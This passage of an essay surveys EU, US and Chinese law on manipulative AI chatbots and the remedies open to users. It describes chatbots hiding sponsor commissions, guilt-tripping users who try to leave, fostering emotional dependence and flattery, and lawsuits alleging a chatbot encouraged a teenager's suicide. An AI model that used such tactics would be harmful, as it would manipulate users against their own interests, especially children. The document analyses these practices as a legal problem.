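In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted those books, and 26.8% did when it only listed them first. The formula gives about 0.56, so a little over half of the people who chose a sponsored book after the sales pitch would have chosen an unsponsored one without it. The regulator still has to show that the pitch impaired their judgment. These figures can't show that, because a chatbot that gave excellent reasons for a book could produce the same ones.

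Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the affected people are. The conditions might apply as follows to Marta's assistant and to a companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty for leaving.

| Condition | Travel assistant with a secret commission | Companion that guilt-trips departing users |
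|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably met. It hides the commission and mentions noise complaints about only one hotel | Probably met. The guilt trip is in plain view, but users may be unable to resist it |
| Distortion | Met if tests show that many more travellers book an Alder hotel | Met if tests show that people stay materially longer |
| Impaired decision | Probably met. Travellers don't learn which hotel is cheaper and better rated | Uncertain. Users know all the relevant facts and stay anyway |
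| Significant harm | Very doubtful. Marta would lose €140 and some sleep | Doubtful for one goodbye, possible after months of heavy use |

Harm is the hardest element to prove in both cases. If 100,000 travellers each lost €140, the total would be €14 million. Because the article mentions harm to a "group of persons", a regulator could argue that these small losses add up to significant harm. A company would reply that no member of the group suffered significant harm. It is unclear from the text which reading is correct.

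Harm from the companion would have to build up to count as significant. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a needy reply kept people about 26 seconds longer than a friendly one. A user who said goodbye ten times a day, and reacted that way every time, would lose about 26 hours a year. It is hard to call that significant harm without evidence of something worse, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends. The Act's preamble allows for harms that accumulate, but Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that legislators did not write the Act with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

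Article 5(1)(b) has fewer conditions. It forbids systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they distort behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes the two bans as complementary. If the departing user is 13, a regulator needn't show a manipulative technique or an impaired decision, only that the system exploited the child's age, distorted the child's behaviour and was likely to do significant harm. According to EPR, a European network of disability services, the Commission's guidelines interpret the ban as protecting people with disabilities from AI that exploits cognitive and other limitations. Loneliness and grief aren't among the listed vulnerabilities, so a recently widowed man of 50 with a good income would have to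 rely on the first ban.

Without a high threshold, the ban on manipulation could cover much of what makes software useful. A fitness app that nags its users is designed to change their behaviour, and so is a language app that repeats words without the user noticing. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that the ban allows the language app if it is open about its methods and respects the user's autonomy. The ban also allows recommendations based on transparent algorithms and the user's own preferences. The requirement of significant harm is the main reason such products stay legal, but it also allows Marta's assistant.

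Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No regulator seems to have fined anyone under the bans so far, which makes their boundaries hard to predict. The law firm Freshfields explains that the guidelines aren't binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision.

Regulators have had more success with simpler rules. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, €5 million under privacy law. The authority found that Luka lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no adequate way to keep children out. Neither finding required it to show how conversations with the app had affected anyone's judgment.

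### Older European rules and the gap between them

When the Commission asked for views on a new consumer law, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing EU law already dealt with the harms in question. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, grants that this argument has "surface appeal".

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 would probably help Marta more than the AI Act. It forbids businesses to hide the commercial purpose of what they tell consumers if this is likely to make the average consumer decide differently, and the harm doesn't have to be significant. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that don't disclose payments for a higher position. A lawyer for the travel company might argue that a chatbot's answer isn't a search result, but keeping quiet about the commission would still look like a misleading omission.

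The argument is weaker for other kinds of manipulative design. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only on online platforms. These are services such as social networks and marketplaces, which store what their users post and spread it to the public. A companion chatbot that talks to one person in private usually isn't one. The article also excludes practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers, so it applies to only a narrow range of practices.

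Regulators then have to rely on the directive's general test of unfairness. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often forbids manipulative design, but observes that the practices have spread anyway because regulators have to build a complicated legal case each time. A company can keep using a profitable design until the case ends.

A DSA Observatory policy brief (2026) proposed that consumer law should cover every influence, design and interaction that people meet online, and should treat exploiting "digital asymmetry" as a failure of professional care. Digital asymmetry is the advantage a company has because it designs the environment and knows far more about its users than they know about it. Under such a rule, a regulator might not have to show that a particular user was vulnerable. But nearly every online business has this advantage, so the outcome of a case would depend on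 what counts as exploiting it.

### The Digital Fairness Act's general ban and blacklist

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would repeal the 2005 directive, move its main rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter on digital practices.

Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but Article 10 would apply to every trader with an online interface, whatever its business model, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. That would close the gap for travel assistants and companion apps. Stanciuc adds that it would cover any company that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the company is based.

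The new ban drops the AI Act's hardest condition, since a design only has to be likely to manipulate. But it's unclear whether the words a chatbot generates count as part of its "interface". Lawmakers had buttons, menus and banners in mind when they first used this language. Including generated words makes sense because a chatbot's interface is almost entirely conversation, but a company could argue that it designed a text box and the model generated the rest. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding a few words about generated content.

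The proposal also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator would only have to show that a company used one. Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026) reported ten of them two days before the proposal came out. The examples on the right are invented.

| Practice in the leaked draft | What a chatbot might do |
|---|---|
| Making it disproportionately harder to cancel than to sign up | Start a subscription in the chat but accept cancellations only by form |
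| Hiding prices or the terms of automatic renewal | Offer a free week of "deeper" conversation and not mention that it renews |
| Wrongly suggesting that there are no alternatives | Tell Marta that the Alder is the only hotel in the area |
| Making false or baseless claims about availability or popularity | Say that most couples choose the Alder, with no figures to support it |
| Repeating scarcity notices during payment | Mention "two rooms left" in every message until she pays |
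| Preselecting extra products or quantities | Add breakfast unless she objects |
| Presenting a refusal as the wrong choice | Reply that people who pick the guesthouse regret it |
| Constantly pressing people to change a choice they have made | Return to the Alder each time she asks about restaurants |
| Using confusing double negatives | Ask whether she would rather not go without insurance |
| Sending notifications that misleadingly suggest someone has contacted the user | Send an alert that "someone is thinking of you" |

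It is unclear whether the last practice includes companion app alerts that name a character. The company could argue that "someone" did contact the user, namely the character, and that the user knows the character is an AI.

More importantly, the list misses some of the tactics that work best in conversation. The item on hidden prices might cover Marta's assistant leaving out the Alder's rate, but no item covers the assistant's warm adjectives or its one-sided remark about noise. The list also doesn't cover a companion character's promise of "one more thing", at least if the character says it only once. The regulator would again have to build a case against these tactics under the general ban.

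The Commission could extend the list without a new law, which would let it respond as researchers identify other tactics. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a legal argument over the power, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for Parliament and the Council, and a new outright ban might count as one.

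A blacklist of manipulative conversational tactics would need precise wording. "Do not flatter users" would be unworkable because people disagree about where kindness becomes flattery. A tester can check "Do not introduce a new topic after the user has said goodbye", but that rule would also forbid an assistant from reminding someone to take their passport.

### Who counts as vulnerable

Under consumer law, regulators normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and attentive. They can use a stricter standard if the practice affects especially vulnerable people. The 2005 directive defines these people by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) of the proposal would replace infirmity with disability and add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

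That would bring in the widower whom Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act leaves out. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, and not just membership of a category, can make someone vulnerable. The test may still be too narrow for companion chatbots. Domínguez de Olazábal describes vulnerability online as situational and gives exhaustion, loneliness and money worries as examples, few of which are grave misfortunes. Someone who is merely tired at midnight may be easy to keep in conversation, and a chatbot can exploit this by predicting when its user will give in, even without data on the reason.

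Some members of the European Parliament doubt that the law should divide consumers in this way. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, told a committee that most people can be deceived online and everyone is at risk (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*). The experiments support her view, since most of them tested ordinary adults and found large effects. But if everyone counted as vulnerable, the stricter standard would become the normal one, and businesses would want to know what an "average" consumer could still handle.

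The proposal does less about companies that look for consumers' weak spots. In its impact assessment, the Commission preferred an option that included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 contains no such blanket ban. It covers profiling of people whom the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, and profiling with sensitive data such as health records. An assistant could apparently still use a person's habit of buying things after arguments to decide when to promote a product, unless the general ban on manipulation prevented it.

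### Enforcement and the road to a final text

Under the present directive, national authorities enforce 27 national versions of the law. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the main reason to switch to a regulation is that the Commission could then investigate widespread infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities acting together on cross-border cases would still have a lower maximum fine, which member states must set at 4% or more of turnover in the countries concerned.

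The difference is large for a global company. Suppose a chatbot provider has a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, €5 billion of it in the affected countries. The Commission could fine it up to €3 billion, while a national fine capped at 4% of turnover in those countries could reach only €200 million. Large fines deter companies only if they expect to get caught, and nobody outside a company can see which replies earn it money. The Commission estimates that the proposed measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of wasted time.

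The proposal now goes through Parliament and the Council, either of which can change it. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which all of it would bind companies by 2030 at the latest. Busch, a law professor, calls the proposal the biggest reform of EU consumer law in 20 years and thinks it fits well with existing rules. The Digital Services Act and the planned KIDS Act would take precedence wherever they overlap with the proposal.

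Companies may already have influenced the result, and they got at least some of what they wanted. Ströbele Romero reports that the Green negotiator Kim van Sparrentak told a parliamentary committee that technology companies had asked for users to be able to switch addictive features off, instead of having them off by default. The Commission chose the off switch, though it had its own reasons.

### Banning dependence

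For children, the Commission has tried to regulate simulated relationships with chatbots as well as interface design. Article 14 of the KIDS Act, which it proposed on 17 September 2026, would require companion chatbots and general chatbots open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

Roeingh illustrates why this is hard to apply. An AI companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed the child and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, but over months the child may come to rely on the companion and see less of other people. The product is also meant to comfort lonely teenagers. The provider has to predict when attachment turns into dependence, which may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old.

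The article is stricter about memory. By default, chatbots could not reuse what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh supports the exception because a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal remarks would lack vital information the next day. But the provider would have to keep and screen all memories to find the ones that matter for safety, so what a child confided would stay on its servers even if the chatbot never mentioned it.

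Two omissions could weaken the rule. It doesn't expressly address training, where a model may learn to be clingy. It would also require micro and small companies to assess the risks before launch but not to monitor them afterwards, even though dependence takes time to develop and a companion app with a dozen employees can have a great many users.

### The FTC's tests in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. Its main general tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which has prohibited unfair or deceptive practices in commerce since 1938.

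A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably, about something that matters to their decision. Leaving out an important fact can be enough. Marta's assistant would probably count as deceptive, because most travellers would want to know that a hotel chain was paying for its recommendations. The FTC wouldn't have to show that anyone suffered significant harm.

Congress wrote a different test for unfairness into the statute in 1994. To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The AI Act leaves open whether a small harm to a large number of people is enough, but under the FTC's 1980 policy statement such a harm can count as substantial, so the harm to the 100,000 travellers could qualify.

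The same statement weakens the case against companion chatbots because it says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A company could also argue that users can avoid the harm by closing the app. The FTC might reply that the chatbot's pleading makes this difficult, or that children can't be expected to manage it, but it would be stretching a test concerned mainly with money, health and safety.

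The FTC has punished manipulative design when it cost users money. In 2022, Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over button layouts that led Fortnite players to buy things by accident. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over how it enrolled people in Prime and obstructed cancellations. A smaller case, closer to chatbots, involved NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers. NGL sent its users computer-generated messages that seemed to come from people they knew, then sold subscriptions that promised to reveal the senders. It agreed to pay $5 million in 2024.

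Those sums may overstate the agency's power. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of section 5 alone, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting refunds in such cases. The Amazon case relied on a separate law about online subscriptions, and no comparable statute covers a chatbot's emotional tactics. But in September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from engagement.

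### State lists of forbidden tactics

State legislators have begun to write the missing rules, mostly for minors. Washington's HB 2225, not yet in force, names tactics that companion chatbots may not use on them. They include

- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave or delete the account,
- praising the user excessively to build attachment or prolong use,
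- encouraging isolation from family and friends, or secrecy towards parents,
- discouraging breaks, and
- asking for purchases as a way to keep the relationship going.

The first item describes much of what De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. A tester can pose as a 15-year-old, say goodbye 200 times and count the replies that break the rule. The tester doesn't have to prove dependence, impaired judgment or harm, which is a clear advantage over the European wording.

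Companies can design around precise rules. Washington's list doesn't clearly cover the "one more thing" message, which doesn't appeal to guilt or sadness. The term "excessive" praise, by contrast, is vague, because a supportive reply to a discouraged pupil could seem excessive to one reader and kind to another.

These rules do little for adults, although many of the most attached users are adults. Part of the reason is political. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, but he told officials to exempt child safety laws from their proposal for a federal law overriding the states. A state therefore takes less risk by limiting its bill to children.

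California has narrowed one such bill and rejected another. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to prevent companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines compelling. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, so the enacted law relies largely on notices and safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 and on the same day vetoed AB 1064, which would have allowed companion chatbots for children only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Industry groups had campaigned against AB 1064, and Newsom said its restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors.

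They had a point about the wording. No company can show that a language model could never produce a harmful reply, so a literal reading would have excluded homework helpers too. But a bad definition doesn't make a bill's aim bad, and the better fix is a narrower list like Washington's.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in Congress in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors, require companies to verify every user's age, and create fines of up to $100,000 for knowingly offering minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct, or for offering chatbots that encourage suicide. A ban on access is easy to describe and doesn't rely on the child's judgment. However, it also requires adults to prove their age and denies teenagers supportive chatbots as well as manipulative ones.

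Bans on posing as a professional are simpler still. They deal with overreach, and they avoid most problems of proof because a licence either exists or doesn't. Illinois prohibited AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and California bars AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. If an AI companion tells a teenager that it is a licensed therapist, the transcript is nearly all the evidence a regulator needs.

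### Free speech

American courts will decide how far laws against manipulative design can go. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial speech, so a state can forbid an AI travel assistant from making false claims about vacancies. It is much harder to forbid an AI companion from saying "I'll miss you", because the statement sells nothing directly and the law would restrict it for its content. Courts usually uphold such laws only if the state shows that they serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

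*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) suggests how demanding this can be. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech even though they are interactive, and that studies linking them to aggression showed at best a correlation. A state defending a ban on guilt trips would have stronger evidence, because De Freitas and colleagues assigned people to farewells at random and could show that the farewells caused them to stay. But those experiments measured how many extra seconds adults kept chatting, and a court would want evidence of harm to children. Even if an American law doesn't make harm part of the offence, the state may still have to prove harm when someone challenges the law.

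A chatbot's replies may also not be protected speech at all. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, in a case against Character.AI over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The judge wasn't persuaded that words produced by a language model necessarily qualify. This was an early ruling by a single trial court. The opposing argument is that developers make expressive choices when they design a character, and that users have a right to receive information and ideas, including from a character they enjoy talking to. This argument doesn't require the chatbot itself to have rights.

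Legislators can lower the risk of a successful free-speech challenge by regulating an app's features instead of what its characters say. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting addictive feeds for minors, though it blocked a rule about displaying the number of "likes". Streaks, unpredictable rewards and timed notifications seem similar to feeds in this respect. A law could also require the app to close when the user presses "exit". Because this rule would apply to a cheerful goodbye as much as to one that makes the user feel guilty, a court would be less likely to see it as censorship.

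### China's rules on human-like AI

China's government faces no comparable limit. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like interactive AI services in December 2025. The final measures followed in April 2026 and took effect on 15 July.

The draft went further than any of the Western laws in forbidding manipulation of adults. Providers could not make it a design goal to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or get them addicted. They also could not use emotional manipulation to lead people into unreasonable decisions. A service offering emotional companionship had to give users an easy way to leave, and to stop promptly when someone asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword. That last rule would deal with both guilt trips and curiosity hooks, and a regulator could quickly check whether a service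 complied.

Rules about "controlling psychology" are much vaguer, so a company can't be sure what they forbid until an official decides. The same draft prohibited content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, so one regulator would judge both whether a companion is too clingy and whether it has said something politically unacceptable. A cautious provider might make its characters less manipulative but also unwilling to discuss a user's complaint about the local government. The exit rule carries much less of this risk because it doesn't require anyone to judge what the chatbot said.

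## Rights and remedies a person can use

When a regulator fines a company, the money normally goes to the state. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, and users got none of it. Someone who wants their money back, a conversation deleted or a decision explained needs a right they can use themselves. People in Europe and California have several such rights, though most concern personal data or automated decisions, and few mention manipulation.

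| Right | Who can use it | What triggers it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (GDPR, Article 15) | People in the EU whose personal data a company uses | A request, with no reason needed | A copy of the data and details of its use, normally within a month |
| Erasure (GDPR, Article 17) | The same people | The company no longer needs the data, used it unlawfully or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn | Deletion, with exceptions such as data needed for a legal claim |
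| Objection (GDPR, Article 21) | The same people | The company relies on its own "legitimate interests" and not on consent | An end to that use, unless the company has compelling grounds |
| Human review (GDPR, Article 22) | The same people | A purely automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects | A human reviewer and a chance to contest the decision |
| Complaint (AI Act, Article 85) | Any person or organisation | Grounds to think that someone has broken the Act | Consideration by the authority, since 2 August 2026 |
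| Explanation (AI Act, Article 86) | The person affected | A harmful decision based on a high-risk AI system | An account of the system's role, possibly not until 2 December 2027 |
| Opt-out and explanation (California's privacy rules) | California residents | A system that replaces human judgment in a major decision | A way to refuse or appeal, and an explanation, from 1 January 2027 |
| Damages (California's SB 243) | Anyone injured by a violation | A companion chatbot operator breaks the law's notice or safety rules | At least $1,000 per violation, since 1 January 2026 |

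### Asking for data, or asking a company to stop

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main privacy law since 2018. It also covers companies based outside the EU that offer services to people there, so an American chatbot company has the same duties to its EU users as a Portuguese one.

Access is the most useful of these rights for someone who suspects manipulation. If Marta asks, the travel company has to send her the conversation, any facts the assistant saved about her and, in most cases, the names of the businesses that received them. She might learn that the assistant had labelled her "hates noise, books late at night", but probably not what Alder pays, because a contract between two companies isn't her personal data.

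The right to object is strongest against direct marketing, which a company must stop on request whatever its reasons. But a company that uses people's stored worries to recommend hotels would probably argue that this is the service they signed up for, not marketing.

Erasure removes material that a system could use against someone later, but if the company has already trained a model on the conversation, deleting the transcript doesn't remove what the model learned. Anyone who might want to complain is better off asking for a copy before requesting erasure, since a company can't hand over a conversation it no longer has.

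Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that the damage doesn't have to be serious, though the claimant still has to prove that some occurred.

### Explanations after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

Article 22 allows purely automated decisions with serious effects only in limited cases, for example with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand that a human review the decision. This right is little help to someone who doesn't know what went wrong, so its usefulness depends heavily on how much the company has to explain.

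An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check. She asked another court to enforce that decision, but it wasn't sure what the company had to do in practice. It referred the question to the Court of Justice, which answered in February 2025.

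According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for another year. Sending her the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't understand it. If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much she may see.

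The part about trade secrets could help people far beyond credit scoring, because companies can no longer refuse to explain a system just by calling it confidential. For chatbots, Article 22 itself is the obstacle, because a flattering answer isn't a decision about anyone and the user can ignore a hotel recommendation. Article 22 is more likely to cover an agent that buys a room without asking, since a contract has legal effects, but it's unclear whether courts would treat the purchase as a decision about the user.

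Even if they did, the explanation might miss the manipulation. The ruling concerns how a company used the person's own data, so Marta's agent could truthfully explain how it used her budget and her dislike of noise but omit how much weight it gave to Alder's commission. She could argue that the commission was part of the procedure "actually applied", and she might win, but that would be a new case.

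### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

A person can complain under Article 85 of the AI Act without being a victim. For example, a researcher who finds that a companion app pressures lonely users could complain on their behalf. The right has applied since 2 August 2026 because the July amendments did not change the Act's general start date, according to *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

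The article guarantees complainants very little. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces its wording, which requires the authority to take complaints into account in its surveillance work but not to pay anyone or answer by a given date. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an authority must tell complainants how their case is progressing, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

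People may also struggle to find the right authority. Under the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and it can act on an Article 85 complaint. That should cover the ordinary ChatGPT app. If Marta's travel company built its assistant on a model it rents from another company, her complaint would normally go to a national authority, but she has no easy way to know whose model the assistant uses.

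Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights and rests on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to *Article 86*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, which is its main advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this makes Article 86 secondary to the GDPR.

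It is also unclear when the right takes effect. The July amendments postponed the requirements for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, while Article 86 is in the ninth. Formally, then, the right has existed since August 2026. But an employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed sections, which define the category, take effect. A rejected applicant may therefore do better to rely on the GDPR for now.

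In a more promising change that attracted less attention, consumer organisations have been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the AI Act since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A consumer group could sue on behalf of thousands of travellers who each lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

### California's opt-outs and lawsuits

California's privacy agency completed its rules on automated decisions in September 2025, and businesses that use such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about credit, housing, education, work and health care when software replaces or largely replaces human judgment. A business must tell people beforehand, explain the result to anyone who asks, and let people opt out unless an exception applies. One exception is for businesses that offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

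Advertising doesn't count as one of these major decisions, so the rules wouldn't cover a slanted hotel recommendation. People also can't sue under the rules and have to complain to the agency or the state's attorney general instead.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, lets anyone who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" sue for a court order, lawyers' fees and damages. The damages are the person's actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum helps because few people could put a dollar value on a month of unhealthy attachment. The right to recover lawyers' fees also matters, since few lawyers would take a $1,000 case unless the other side might have to pay them.

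To collect the $1,000, users have to show that the missing notice caused them an injury, which will be hard for adults who knew all along that their companion was software. The law also leaves open what counts as one violation. If a 15-year-old had 40 sessions of more than three hours without the required reminder, the family's lawyer would ask for $40,000, while the company would call it a single continuing failure and offer $1,000.

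SB 243 has no general rule against manipulation, and it exempts bots used only for customer service. In *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, FPF expects uncertainty about which general-purpose chatbots the law covers.

Children have a stronger claim under California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law requires companies to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. According to the California Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*, these include excessive flattery and emotionally manipulative replies that foster reliance and isolate children from friends and family. Families can sue if a violation harms them. SB 1119 and Washington's HB 2225 are among the few laws that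 give private individuals a claim over manipulation by a chatbot.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyses a June draft of the bill. Under that draft, a chatbot was sycophantic if it validated users' preferences with the main "purpose or effect" of increasing engagement, and excessively sycophantic if this was likely to seriously impair the user's autonomy or choices. A family could therefore have relied on the effect alone, without internal emails showing that anyone planned it. The draft allowed actual and punitive damages but had no $1,000 minimum.

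### How claims have gone

The best-known lawsuits concern deaths. Their complaints describe in detail what a chatbot wrote and what followed. News reports often repeat these accounts as fact, although most of the claims are still allegations.

| Case | What the complaint alleges | What a court or authority has found |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (Florida, 2024) | A companion chatbot drew a 14-year-old into an intense relationship and contributed to his suicide | Nothing on the facts. A judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 |
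| *Raine v. OpenAI* (California, 2025) | ChatGPT encouraged a 16-year-old's suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death | Nothing on the cause of death. OpenAI denies responsibility |
| Italy's authority against Luka (2025) | The case began with an investigation, not a lawsuit | Luka had no valid legal basis for using Replika users' data and no adequate age checks |
| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI (2026) | OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't | Nothing so far |

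Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. Her claims included negligence and defective design, which don't require proof that anyone meant to manipulate him. The judge let the design claims continue despite Character.AI's argument that the law protects its chatbot's words as speech. That ruling is useful to later plaintiffs, but the parties settled, so no court will decide in this case whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

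Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, after whom California named its new law. The State Senate's press release says he died "after coaching by ChatGPT". This is the family's allegation, and OpenAI disputes it, arguing that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help and that he got around its safeguards.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Besides claims about safety, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. States can investigate before they sue and don't depend on one family's phone for evidence. If they win, though, the money may be mainly penalties rather than compensation.

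The only firm findings in the table are the Italian ones, about privacy and age checks. The two private cases got this far partly because the harm was terrible and visible, and the parents found the conversations after their sons had died. Someone who lost €140 or a few months of evenings is unlikely to have a case like theirs.

### When the company fails

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of states told the court in Delaware that any sale would have to deal with child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that this notice only reserved the states' right to object.

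In November, state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's plan to auction its users' chats along with its other assets. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) counts 41 states and the District of Columbia among the objectors. The attorneys general say Character.AI had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The sale was to include the chats of 2.1 million minors, and the only bidder the company had disclosed was created a day before Character.AI picked it. Officials said the material included explicit conversations with children (Bell, 2026, *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat*).

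In early December, Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said the buyer would receive users' data, but not the accounts or data of anyone under 18. The states' objection may have helped protect the children. The buyer will apparently still get what adults confided, despite the alleged promise. US bankruptcy law restricts sales that break a company's own privacy policy, but a judge can still approve one after an independent ombudsman has examined it.

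People with claims for money are in a weak position. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against a company, and the people suing have to queue with its other creditors. Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy come first. Ordinary creditors then share what remains, so each receives roughly

$$\text{payment} = \text{claim} \times \frac{\text{sale proceeds} - \text{debts paid first}}{\text{total of ordinary claims}}.$$

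Suppose $20 million of a $32 million sale goes to lenders and costs, and ordinary creditors are owed $240 million. (Only the sale price resembles Character.AI's.) The remaining $12 million would pay those creditors five cents on the dollar. A person awarded $1,000 under SB 243 would receive $50, and a bereaved family awarded $5 million would receive $250,000.

A person can recover more from a bankrupt company if it had insurance, or if a second defendant has money to pay. Garcia, for example, also sued Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. A claim against a company that buys the product in bankruptcy is less likely to succeed, because the buyer can usually take it over free of the seller's old debts.

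Unlike damages, deletion keeps its value even when a company has little money left. If Character.AI had erased a user's chats before the auction, it would have none of them to sell. A user who waited for damages could receive $50 and still have their conversations end up on someone else's servers.

### A right not to be manipulated

Some scholars, including Cass Sunstein in *Manipulation* (2025), propose a right not to be manipulated. Sunstein regards manipulation as a kind of trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity to reflect and choose. He wouldn't have the law punish all of it, and would begin with the worst cases, such as companies that take people's money through hidden terms.

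Others start from freedom of thought, which human rights treaties already protect. The lawyer Susie Alegre argues in *Freedom to Think* (2022) that this freedom includes the right to keep our thoughts private and not to have them manipulated. In a 2021 report, Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, listed protection from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts as one of the right's likely elements.

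Freedom of thought is attractive to campaigners because it is absolute. Governments can restrict speech to protect public safety, but they can't justify interfering with what someone thinks. This also makes the right hard to apply to chatbots. A court that found an interference couldn't weigh it against the product's benefits, so it would have to define interference narrowly or risk outlawing much of advertising. The treaties also primarily bind governments, so a user seeking a remedy such as a refund would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them from a company, which is a slow process.

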